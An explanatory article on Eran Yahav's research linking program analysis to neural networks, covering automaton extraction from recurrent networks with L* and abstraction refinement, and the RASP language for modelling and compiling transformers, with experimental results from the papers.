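# Eran Yahav on understanding neural networks as programs

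## Yahav's work on program analysis and the idea of a network as a program

Eran Yahav is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, and a co-founder of Tabnine, which makes AI tools for programmers. His field is programming languages, and for most of his career he has built software that analyzes other software. Around 2018 he and his colleagues turned to trained neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Yahav and his co-authors try to recover one as a small machine or program whose behaviour a person can check.

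Yahav's earlier work explains much of how he and his colleagues approached neural networks. According to POPL's *Robin Milner Award Talk* (2021), the notice for a prize lecture at a leading programming-languages conference, much of his research concerned static reasoning about concurrent programs. These programs run several threads at once, and the programmer does not control the order in which the threads' steps interleave. Yahav later moved to program synthesis, the automatic construction or repair of programs, and then to machine learning on large collections of code. His Technion page, which lists publications up to 2019, places two 2018 papers on recurrent neural networks under PRIME ("Programming with Millions of Examples"), a project meant to help programmers by learning from public code. He did not list the question of what a network has learned as a separate project, so it seems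 to have grown out of his work on coding tools.

### Static analysis and abstraction

Static analysis is a way to draw conclusions about every possible run of a program without running it. No algorithm can do this perfectly for all programs, so analysts replace the program's exact states with coarser ones, a step they call abstraction.

In *Synthesis of Synchronization*, a set of slides for a 2011 summer school, Yahav worked through a small example. A program sets x to 3 and y to 1, adds 1 to y a number of times that depends on an input i, and then checks that x + y is greater than zero. Because i can be any whole number, the program has infinitely many possible states, and testing cannot cover them all. The analyser discards the actual values and keeps only their signs, written as +, 0, − or, where the sign is unknown, a question mark.

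Each instruction now needs a version that works on signs. Adding 1 to zero or a positive number gives a positive number. Adding 1 to a negative number gives a question mark, because −1 becomes 0 while −5 stays negative. The analyser starts the loop with x and y positive and i unknown. After one pass it is back in the same abstract state, so it has nothing further to explore. Two positive numbers have a positive sum, so the check holds on every run.

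Yahav then changed the loop so that it subtracts 2 from y and adds 3. This still adds 1 overall, and the check still never fails. But a positive number minus 2 has an unknown sign, and adding 3 leaves the sign unknown, so the analyser can no longer prove anything about the sum and raises a false alarm. Yahav said that with this kind of abstraction "a yes is a yes" and "a no is a maybe", because it covers everything the program can do and some things it cannot.

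The usual remedy is refinement, which splits an abstract state when it turns out to have merged states that behave differently. Here, tracking a lower bound for y instead of its sign would be enough. The bound is 1 on entering the loop, −1 after the subtraction and 2 after the addition, and these bounds complete the proof. In practice, analysts automate this process. The tool tries a proof, and if it finds an abstract run that seems to break the specification but is spurious, it refines the abstraction to exclude that run and tries again.

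### Saint: changing the program instead

When a proof fails, refining the abstraction is not the only way out. In a project called Saint, short for "Synthesis using Abstract Interpretation", Yahav and his colleagues also allowed the tool to alter the program until the existing abstraction was good enough. In 2010 Vechev, Yahav and Yorsh, in *Abstraction-Guided Synthesis of Synchronization*, explained the method with three threads that share variables, all starting at zero:

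- Thread 1 adds z to x, twice.
- Thread 2 adds 1 to z, twice.
- Thread 3 sets y1 to f(x), then sets y2 to x, then checks that y1 and y2 differ. The function f returns 3 when x is 1, 6 when x is 2, and 5 otherwise.

Exactly one interleaving breaks the check. Thread 2 raises z to 1, thread 1 raises x to 1, and thread 3 computes y1 = 3. Then thread 2 raises z to 2, thread 1 raises x to 3, and thread 3 copies 3 into y2. The programmer can prevent this by putting any one of the three pairs of steps in an atomic section, a block of instructions that other threads cannot interrupt.

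Suppose the tool tracks only whether y1 and y2 are even or odd. It can make thread 2's two additions atomic, which removes the real bug. Yet it still cannot prove the program correct, because y1 may now be 5 or 6 and y2 is always even. At this point it has a choice. It can make thread 1 atomic as well, so that y1 is always odd. Or it can refine the abstraction to ranges of values, which shows at once that y1 lies between 5 and 6 and y2 between 0 and 4. How much the tool has to restrict the program depends on how much it can see:

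| What the abstraction tracks | Atomic sections needed for a proof |
|---|---|
| Even or odd | Thread 1 and thread 2 |
| Range of each variable | Thread 1 or thread 2 |
| Ranges plus simple relations between pairs of variables | Any one of the three pairs of steps |

Every atomic section removes some parallelism, so a coarse abstraction makes the resulting program slower. The prototype handled only simple numerical abstractions. For each of the five example programs in Yahav's 2011 slides, it needed one or two refinements and between 2 and 56 restrictions of the program.

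Only half of this scheme applies directly to the work on extracting automata from networks, where the abstraction changes but the network stays fixed. The other half has a looser parallel in later experiments by Gail Weiss, Yahav's doctoral student. In *Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2022) reports training some transformers further to make their internal patterns match those of a hand-written program.

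### From programs to networks, and back

Yahav's short 2018 paper *From Programs to Interpretable Deep Models and Back* is about the connection between code and networks. He is its sole author, but a note credits joint work with Weiss, Yoav Goldberg, Uri Alon and others. The first half is about using networks to understand programs. Its main example is code2vec, a network that takes a piece of code and predicts a descriptive label for it.

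code2vec begins by parsing the code into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. It then collects paths through the tree, for instance from one occurrence of a variable up to a shared ancestor and down to the next occurrence. Each path, together with what stands at its ends, receives a learned vector c. The network has to combine an arbitrary number of these vectors into one, and it does so with a weighted average:

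v = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ

The weight αᵢ depends on the dot product of cᵢ with a single "attention vector", which the network learns along with its other parameters. Simpler schemes, such as keeping only the most important path or averaging all paths equally, gave poor results. The trained model assigned a probability of 77.34% to the label "reverseArray" for a snippet that only moves array elements around and doesn't contain that name.

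Every path has a weight, so one can draw the paths on top of the code and make the heavily weighted ones thicker. Yahav called the model "partially interpretable" for this reason. The word "partially" matters because a thick line shows which part of the input counted most towards one prediction, but does not give the reader a rule for working out the model's answer to the next snippet.

In the second half Yahav turned from what networks reveal about programs to what the networks themselves have learned. He concluded that attention over syntax paths gives some insight into what drives certain models, but that recurrent networks need a different approach. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its state, after each symbol. If h is the current state and x the next symbol, the new state is g(h, x), where g is a function learned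 in training. When the task is to accept or reject sequences, a second function f maps each state to "accept" or "reject". A plain RNN has no list of weighted pieces to draw. It keeps all its information about the sequence so far in one vector, often with hundreds of entries, which is presumably why the code2vec method did not help here.

An RNN is structured like a state machine, and Yahav based his approach on this similarity. The textbook example of a state machine is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states, one of them the starting state, and a table giving the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. A DFA needs only two states to recognise strings with an even number of a's. It switches between them at every a, stays put on any other letter, and accepts in the state where it began. An RNN trained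 to accept or reject strings also has an initial state, moves from each state to a definite next state for every symbol, and classifies every state as accepting or rejecting. But its states are points in a high-dimensional space, and there may be infinitely many of them.

Yahav wanted to find a DFA that mimics a given network, without altering the network's architecture or needing its original training data. He did not expect an exact match. Nobody knows in advance how long a string must be to reveal all of a network's behavior, so in practice no finite set of observations establishes that the DFA and the network agree on every string. He also had a practical motive, since some networks with perfect test scores turned out to misclassify simple strings, and he advised treating evidence from test sets with "extreme caution".

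### Abstracting, extracting and compiling

Three operations recur in this line of work. *Abstracting* a network merges many of its internal states into a few, as the sign analysis merges all positive numbers into a single value. *Extracting* a description produces a separate object, such as a DFA, that a person can read and run without the network. *Compiling* turns a written program into a network that carries it out, or at least into a plan of the parts such a network would need.

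Yahav's work on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, draws on compilation. A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel, in a fixed number of layers, and moves information between positions through components called attention heads. It does not update one state symbol by symbol as an RNN does, so a DFA describes it poorly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a small programming language, RASP, to model transformers instead. A Technion talk abstract calls RASP "a symbolic abstraction" of how transformers behave.

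Much other research on the inside of networks looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are enough to produce a given behaviour. Finding a circuit narrows down where a computation happens, but researchers must still work out what the computation is. An extracted program, by contrast, may reproduce the network's answers without showing which components produce them.

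Writing alone, Yahav has asked what trained models have learned, described an RNN as a state machine, and proposed extracting a readable model from it. The technical vocabulary of abstraction and refinement for networks comes from joint work, as does RASP. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) described their method as a combination of "exact learning and abstraction". The idea that the three operations form a single programme descended from his verification research is an interpretation of his work. The sole-author paper cites neither Saint nor any of his other verification research. His recent interviews, in Software Engineering Radio's *Eran Yahav on the Tabnine AI Coding Assistant* (2025) and Pulse 2.0's *Tabnine*, concern only coding tools, and the trust he discusses there is trust in generated code,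 not an understanding of the model that wrote it.

The best evidence for the reading is that Weiss and colleagues applied the refinement cycle of program analysis to a recurrent network's state vectors. They credit the idea of abstracting such a network to Christian Omlin and Lee Giles, who in 1996 divided a network's state space into regions and treated each region as one state of an automaton. Omlin and Giles, like others after them, fixed the division in advance and could not tell when it was too coarse. Weiss and colleagues start with a single region covering the whole space and split it only when particular input strings prove that it has merged states that behave differently.

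The sign analysis covers every run of a program, so a "yes" answer can be trusted. The abstraction of a network carries no such guarantee, because it takes each region's behaviour from a single sampled state. An automaton that agrees with the abstraction may therefore still differ from the network. Any disagreement that Weiss and colleagues report is real, because they first run the disputed string through the network.

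## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

Improving an abstraction of a network requires finding strings on which the abstraction fails. Weiss and colleagues found such strings with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* reconstructs an unknown DFA by querying a "teacher", which in their method is the trained network.

### How L* builds an automaton

In L*, a learner asks a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete DFA and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

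L* keeps the answers to its membership queries in a table, with beginnings of strings as rows and possible continuations as columns. Suppose the language is all strings over a and b with an even number of a's, and the only continuation so far is the empty string. The empty string is in the language and "a" is not, so these two beginnings must lead to different states. The rows for "b" and "aa" match the row for the empty string, and the row for "ab" matches the row for "a". Each state now has a transition for each letter, so L* proposes the two-state DFA.

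Two rows that match so far may still differ on an untested continuation. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the theorem behind this. Call two beginnings w and v equivalent if, for every continuation z, the strings wz and vz are either both in the language or both outside it. A language has a DFA exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and its smallest DFA has one state per class. L* can test only finitely many continuations, and each counterexample supplies one it had missed. L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits the answers so far.

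### Answering equivalence queries

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can list a network's states and compare them with those of a DFA. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest gap between the probabilities that an RNN and a probabilistic automaton assign to a string from a finite set. That problem is closely related to answering equivalence queries, so the result suggests that no shortcut exists for them either.

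Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the DFA with a finite abstraction of the network. A partition assigns every state vector to one of finitely many regions. Starting from the network's initial state, the algorithm feeds in each letter, notes the region where the new state lands, and carries on from there unless it has already visited that region. Meanwhile it follows the same letters through the proposed DFA and records which DFA state goes with which region. The DFA has no redundant states, so each region should go with exactly one. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

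- The network accepts the current string and the DFA rejects it, or the reverse. L* receives the string as a counterexample.
- Two strings, w₁ and w₂, reach the same region but different DFA states. Some continuation s must then make the DFA accept one of w₁s and w₂s and reject the other, while the abstraction treats them alike. The algorithm runs both strings through the network. If the network contradicts the DFA on either one, L* receives that string as a counterexample. If the network agrees with the DFA on both, the abstraction is at fault and the region has to be split.

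The even-a's language gives a simple example of the second case. Suppose L* has proposed the correct two-state DFA and the partition is still a single region. The empty string and "a" fall into the same region but lead to different DFA states. Like the DFA, the network accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so the algorithm splits the region.

It makes the split by training a support-vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two sets of points. The classifier separates the state vector that caused the conflict from the vectors that had reached the region earlier. Each split adds exactly one region.

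The first split is an exception. It cuts the space along the dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most. The experiments used ten dimensions, which gives up to 1,024 regions at once. This crude step matters a good deal. When Weiss and colleagues removed it in the extended version of the paper, along with some random test strings used as an extra check, the method accepted tiny automata that agreed with their networks on only about 54% to 75% of strings. In another set of runs, the final partitions averaged 1,029 to 1,035 regions, so the later one-at-a-time splits seem to have added only about five to eleven.

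The conflict rule resembles a choice made by Saint, Yahav's earlier tool for concurrent programs. When a proof failed, Saint either changed the program or refined the abstraction, much as a disagreement here leads to a change in the DFA or a finer abstraction. The extraction papers do not mention Saint, so the parallel is an interpretation. It is also incomplete, because Saint could often choose either repair, whereas here the network's answer determines which one is needed.

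The method checks every disagreement between the DFA and the abstraction against the network, so all counterexamples are real. Every state of the final DFA is also based on concrete inputs, so the DFA is never more complicated than the language that the network accepts. But when the DFA and the abstraction agree, both may still be wrong about the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that poorly matched a network trained on a five-state language.

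### Balanced parentheses

Balanced parentheses are a revealing test because no DFA can recognise them to unlimited depth; it would need more states for every extra level of nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language. These are the two common RNN designs with "gates", which control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Each network trained on about 44,600 strings of parentheses and the letters a to z, nested up to 11 levels deep, and classified all of them correctly.

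The first counterexample in the extraction from the GRU was "))". The second, "(())", took 1.2 seconds to find and added a second level of nesting to the DFA. Each later counterexample, starting with "((()))", added one more level, up to a depth of eight.

The next counterexample, which broke the earlier pattern, was a deeply nested string with a letter v inside and unbalanced parentheses. The network accepted it, although the DFA had correctly rejected it as unbalanced. Once corrected to match the network, the DFA only loosely resembled the intended language. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the GRU had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data.

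They repeated the extraction with random strings as the only source of counterexamples, again with a limit of 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training set | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

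The percentages understate the difference, since an automaton that handles only two levels still agrees with the GRU on 87% of the training set. Random search does badly because deeply nested strings are rare. The only four-symbol string with two levels is "(())", and drawing four symbols uniformly from the 28 available produces it once in 614,656 tries on average. Random search did not find the unbalanced string that the GRU accepts.

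### Simple languages and older methods

The usual benchmark is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over 0 and 1 that date from 1982. One is the set of all strings without three 0s in a row. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on each language and recovered each from its network in under two seconds. This is weak evidence for the abstraction because the largest language needs only five states. In the extended version, they also recovered all seven using only random test strings, in about ten seconds each.

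Yahav and his coauthors then generated 54 random DFAs with five or ten states, trained a network on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 of the 54 runs, the extracted automaton accepted exactly the language the network had been trained on. Some of the other runs produced automata with far too many states. One for a ten-state language had 155 states, but it agreed with its network on more than 99% of test strings.

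Omlin and Giles made their fixed partition by dividing every dimension of the state space into equal intervals, a method known as quantization. Their networks had eight hidden values, but a network with 50 would have 2⁵⁰ regions, about a quadrillion, even with only two intervals per value. When Weiss and colleagues tried quantization on their ten-state languages, it did not complete an automaton within 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states, and almost no string of length 1,000 had a complete path through them.

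An alternative is k-means clustering, which sorts a sample of state vectors into k groups. It performed better than the first paper suggested. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues report that it did as well as their own method on GRUs trained on five-state languages. On LSTMs, its average agreement with the network ranged from about 65% to 98%, usually well below that of their method. They could not explain why the results differed between the two architectures.

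### When extraction stalls

Some networks with perfect test scores never yielded a small automaton. One was an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and "5x.nem". L* produced a DFA with 134 states after 178 seconds, then ran out of time before producing another. That DFA's accuracy on the training set was close to random, so the counterexamples were the only useful output.

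A GRU trained on JSON lists without nesting also had perfect training and test scores. A DFA with six states can describe these lists, but after 400 seconds the extracted automaton had 441 states. It matched the network on every sampled string, but the extraction had still not finished. Despite its perfect scores, the network accepted malformed strings such as "[S,", where S stands for a text item.

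L* causes much of the delay. It treats every answer from the network as correct, so every quirk of the network may force it to add states. Each new state adds rows to the table L* must fill in, and each new continuation adds a column. In experiments on imperfectly trained networks, equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on a single round of extending the table. Long counterexamples add to the delay. In the first experiments they often made the DFA much larger without making it much more accurate, so the method always returns the shortest counterexample it has found. A later test instead used counterexamples sampled from a network's own predictions. The first one had 57 symbols, and L* failed to produce another DFA within the time limit.

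Weiss and colleagues regard a large automaton as a finding about the network, and the theory of L* supports them. L* assigns two inputs to different states only when adding the same continuation to both makes the network give different answers. No DFA with fewer than 441 states can therefore reproduce this network exactly, which means the network did not learn the six-state rule. However, a 441-state diagram is too large to read as an explanation of what it learned instead.

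Sometimes the automaton also shows where the network's behavior goes wrong. In the extended version, the authors trained a GRU on strings with three types of bracket and the neutral letters a, b and c. For a while, each counterexample added a new legal nesting to the DFA. Then one counterexample increased it from 26 states to 47. By tracing paths through the larger diagram, they found that the network accepted "[([a]])", whose brackets close in the wrong order. The first mistake on that path came at the letter a, which changed the state even though a neutral letter should leave it unchanged.

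### Networks that count

Extraction may also never finish when a network has learned its task well. In the companion paper *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav studied RNNs that store numbers with limited precision and take one step per input symbol. They found that under these limits LSTMs can count but GRUs cannot.

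The reason lies in how each network updates a single number in its state. In an LSTM the new value is

c′ = f·c + i·u

where c is the old value, u is a proposed change between −1 and 1, and the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1. With both gates at 1 and u at 1 or −1, the LSTM adds or subtracts exactly one, and c can keep growing. In a GRU the new value is

h′ = z·h + (1 − z)·u

Each value in a GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old value and the proposed one, so it always stays between −1 and 1. A GRU can imitate counting within that range only by placing the values closer and closer together.

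An experiment tested this on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100 in training. The LSTM classified such strings well up to n = 256, and one of its ten memory values visibly rose with each a and fell with each b. Its counting was slightly inexact, so errors built up in longer strings. The GRU failed even within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many for n above 38.

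Any RNN on a real computer has only finitely many states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple RNNs with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that DFAs do. But a DFA needs more states for each additional number it must remember. When Weiss and colleagues ran their extraction method on an LSTM trained on the same language, it produced a series of automata that were correct up to larger and larger n, reaching n = 20 when time ran out. None of these automata contains the rule "as many b's as a's", though the series suggests it. The extended version describes later work in which Yellin and Weiss inferred a grammar from such a series of DFAs.

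### Probabilities, trees and transformers

Language models assign probabilities to the next symbol rather than accepting or rejecting strings. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to this case by giving each state of the automaton a probability for every possible next symbol. An RNN may produce endlessly many slightly different sets of probabilities, so the algorithm treats two sets as equal if no entry differs by more than a chosen tolerance. This complicates grouping rows into states, because A may be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart. For equivalence queries, they returned to sampling. They noted that the algorithm also runs on transformers, but that a transformer, unlike an RNN, is not analogous to the resulting automaton.

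*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from recorded runs of an RNN instead of queries, and can handle very large or even infinite alphabets. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the attention step of a single-layer transformer as a recurrence that keeps two running totals, then approximates the result with a weighted automaton. This approximation needs a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and strings of at most two symbols, the table has more than 2.5 billion rows.

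da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, applied a descendant of L* to a transformer trained on balanced brackets. Their automata read trees, which represent nesting directly, so they do not need extra states for every level of depth. The method sees only the network's yes-or-no decisions and answers equivalence queries by sampling. On the i-th query it draws

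n = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

random trees. This keeps the chance of accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such trees below δ. With both set at 1%, the first query takes 530 trees. Weiss and colleagues' abstraction offers no such statistical guarantee. On the other hand, the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of trees, and the balanced-parentheses experiment showed how easily a network's errors can hide among strings that random draws almost never produce.

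Da Silva and Yovine extend an earlier method that ran the network only on strings with properly matched brackets and counted all others as rejected. Under that rule, the automaton for the transformer had 2 states. When they also ran the network on badly matched strings, the automaton had as many as 53.

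## RASP, a programming language for transformers

Automata are a natural model for RNNs but not for transformers, which carry no state from symbol to symbol. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed an equally simple model for transformers, a programming language called the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Whereas automaton extraction starts from a trained network, a RASP user writes a program for a task and then works out what size of transformer could run it.

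### The operations

Given an input of n symbols, a RASP program works only with sequences of length n and n-by-n tables. It starts from two sequences: *tokens*, which holds the input symbols, and *indices*, which holds their positions, numbered from 0. Elementwise operations do the same calculation at every position. For example, on the input "hey", indices + 1 gives [1, 2, 3].

To move information between positions, a program must use two operations, select and aggregate. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "is less than". It returns a selector, a table of true and false values with a row for each position receiving information and a column for each position that might supply it. An entry is true if the comparison holds between the column's key and the row's query. Aggregate takes a selector and a sequence of values and, for each row,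 averages the values at the positions marked true. If only one position is marked true, aggregate copies its value unchanged, so a program can also move letters.

Each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer:

| RASP | What it does | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| tokens, indices | Supply the symbols and their positions | The vectors that enter the first layer |
| Elementwise operations | Calculate at each position separately | Feed-forward layers, small networks that process each position on its own |
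| select | Decides which positions each position reads from | The pattern of weights in an attention head |
| aggregate | Averages the selected values | The weighted averaging in the same head |
| selector_width | Counts the true values in each row | One or two attention heads and some feed-forward calculation |

RASP's main simplification is in the selector, where a position is either selected or not, and all selected positions count equally. A real attention head can give every position a different weight.

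### Reversing "hey" and counting the letters of "hello"

To reverse a word, each position must read from the position at the opposite end, which is length − indices − 1. For "hey" this gives the queries [2, 1, 0]. The program selects the positions whose index equals the query:

| Reading position | h (0) | e (1) | y (2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, looking for 2 | F | F | **T** | y |
| 1, looking for 1 | F | **T** | F | e |
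| 2, looking for 0 | **T** | F | F | h |

Aggregating the tokens with this selector gives "yeh". The input does not include the length, so the program also has to compute it. Every position averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and the inverse of that average is the length. For "hey", the average is 1/3, so the length is 3.

To count how often each letter of "hello" occurs, the program selects all positions with the same letter and applies selector_width:

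| Reading position | h | e | l | l | o | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | **T** | F | F | F | F | 1 |
| e | F | **T** | F | F | F | 1 |
| l | F | F | **T** | **T** | F | 2 |
| l | F | F | **T** | **T** | F | 2 |
| o | F | F | F | F | **T** | 1 |

For "hello", the result is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. Attention computes averages, not counts, so selector_width has to derive the count from an average. Suppose the input begins with a start marker. Every position selects the marker as well as its matching letters, and averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. A position with w matching letters gets 1/(w + 1), from which a feed-forward layer can compute w. For each l in "hello", the average is 1/3, so w is 2. Without a marker, the first letter is used instead, and a second attention head must check whether that letter is also a match.

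### From a program to layers and heads

The compiler traces which operations depend on which. It assigns each aggregation to an attention head in a later layer than any aggregation whose result it uses. It puts elementwise operations in the feed-forward part of the earliest layer where their inputs are ready. Two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector.

Reversal therefore takes two layers with one head each. The first head finds the length, the first feed-forward layer turns it into queries, and the second head moves the letters. Counting letters takes one layer, with one head if there is a start marker and two if there is not.

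Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, RASP has no loops that run until the input meets some condition. Such a loop could repeat an aggregation any number of times, and each repetition would need another layer.

Even without loops, Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that recognises properly nested brackets of any number of types, to any depth, with a fixed number of layers and heads. It works out the depth of every bracket by counting, then numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. In "(())()", the four outer brackets are numbered 1 to 4, so bracket 2 closes bracket 1, and bracket 4 closes bracket 3. The program then looks up each closing bracket's partner and checks that their types match. However, it does not specify how large the network's vectors must be to store all these numbers.

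### Three experiments with trained transformers

Weiss and colleagues first tested whether the predicted sizes are large enough. They chose eight tasks: reversal, letter counts with and without a start marker, double counts (how many different letters share each letter's frequency), sorting, listing letters by frequency, and checking brackets of one and of two types. For each task they trained four transformers of the predicted size on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 symbols. The best network for each task got more than 99.5% of output symbols right, except on listing by frequency, where it got 95.99%.

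Only some of these networks had learned the program's attention patterns. In the network that counted letters in inputs with a start marker, the trained head closely matched the program's selector. In the reversal network, the second-layer head matched the program, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly. The network apparently determined the length another way. A network may therefore have the right size and give the right answers while running a different program.

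The second experiment tested whether smaller networks would be enough. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The networks in the last column have one fewer layer, but twice as many heads per layer and vectors twice as long.

| Task | Predicted layers, heads | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2, 1 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
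| Letter counts, no marker | 1, 2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double counts | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sorting | 2, 1 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Listing by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

Without the second layer, accuracy falls sharply on reversal and double counts but only slightly on the bracket tasks. The prediction for two types of bracket also relies on an operation that is not part of RASP; without it, the task needs four layers.

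Using one layer instead of two barely affects sorting, because the smaller network learned another method. The RASP program counts how many symbols should come before each symbol, then uses a second layer to move each one to its place. This works for any alphabet, but the networks were trained on only 100 different symbols. The one-layer network spread its attention fairly evenly, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that it counted how often each symbol occurs and built the sorted sequence from those counts. A RASP program therefore gives an upper bound on the network size a task requires, since a network may learn a smaller solution that the programmer did not consider.

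In the third experiment, they trained networks to imitate the programs, penalizing both wrong answers and attention patterns that differed from the program's. The networks for double counts, sorting and listing by frequency all reached at least 99% accuracy, with attention patterns similar to the intended ones. Gradient training can therefore reach these solutions when it includes the target attention patterns, but the experiment provides little evidence about what networks learn without them.

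### From a layout to actual weights

The 2021 compiler plans the layers and heads but does not produce weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler, built at Google DeepMind, that produces weights for programs written in much of the language. It first lists every value that each sequence in the program could take, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. It then turns elementwise operations into lookup tables or approximate formulas inside feed-forward layers, and selectors into attention weights. Each sequence gets its own dimensions in the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

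Tracr leaves out some features of RASP. Programs cannot join selectors with "and" or "or", because a single attention head has no natural way to do this. Tracr also requires a start marker, which a position reads from when it has selected nothing else. After rewriting a few programs, Lindner and colleagues could compile all the tasks from the 2021 paper.

A compiled network is useful for testing interpretability tools because its designers know what it computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of such test cases, with 121 and 86 programs. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on them as "a minimum bar".

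One of their own experiments shows how easily a network can depart from its program. They compressed a compiled sorting network to use shorter vectors, training only the compression. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a symbol might move to, while the compressed one seems to have stored the target position as a single number.

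Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) brought loops back in *ALTA* by using the same weights in every layer and letting the number of layers depend on the input. Their parity program, which determines whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, passes a running answer one position to the right in each layer, so a string of length N takes N − 1 layers. ALTA also replaces Tracr's full lookup tables with short lists of rules, which in some cases makes the feed-forward layers smaller by many orders of magnitude.

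### Where RASP is too powerful

Standard transformers probably cannot run everything that RASP can express. For example, a RASP program can compute parity in very few operations, by counting the 1s and taking the remainder after dividing by 2, but transformers are notoriously bad at learning parity.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, trace the gap to three assumptions:

- RASP gives unselected positions a weight of exactly zero. Real attention uses the softmax function, which gives every position it can see at least a small weight.
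- RASP compares keys and queries in any way the programmer likes, whereas a real head can only take dot products of vectors.
- RASP lets feed-forward layers compute any function. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, list addition and maximum among the operations that these layers can do exactly, but multiplication and tests such as "is x greater than 0?" only approximately.

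Later dialects restrict RASP to make it easier to prove what they can express. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, introduced B-RASP, which has only true and false values and lets each attention operation read from a single position. B-RASP can express exactly what transformers with this kind of attention can, and it cannot express parity, which a two-state DFA can recognise.

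C-RASP, the dialect of Yang and Chiang, moves information only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition. Every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with softmax attention, for inputs of any length. To check whether a string of round brackets is balanced, for instance, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end.

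RASP is also limited, in every dialect, to programs that a person can write. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it, since nobody knows how to write one in any programming language.

### Predicting what transformers learn

A program shows that some setting of the weights solves a task, but not that training will find it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a link between the two. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to achieve length generalization, correct performance on inputs longer than any in training, under three conditions:

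- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP restricted to operations that seem easy to learn. It allows only small whole numbers, and a program may compare positions or step to a neighbouring one but not do other arithmetic with them.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program also fits them.

They tested four tasks with short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized well to longer inputs on all four. For example, a network trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. Transformers failed to generalize on three tasks without short programs: addition, parity, and copying sequences with repeated symbols. For addition and parity,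 accuracy was no better than chance on inputs just five symbols longer than those in training.

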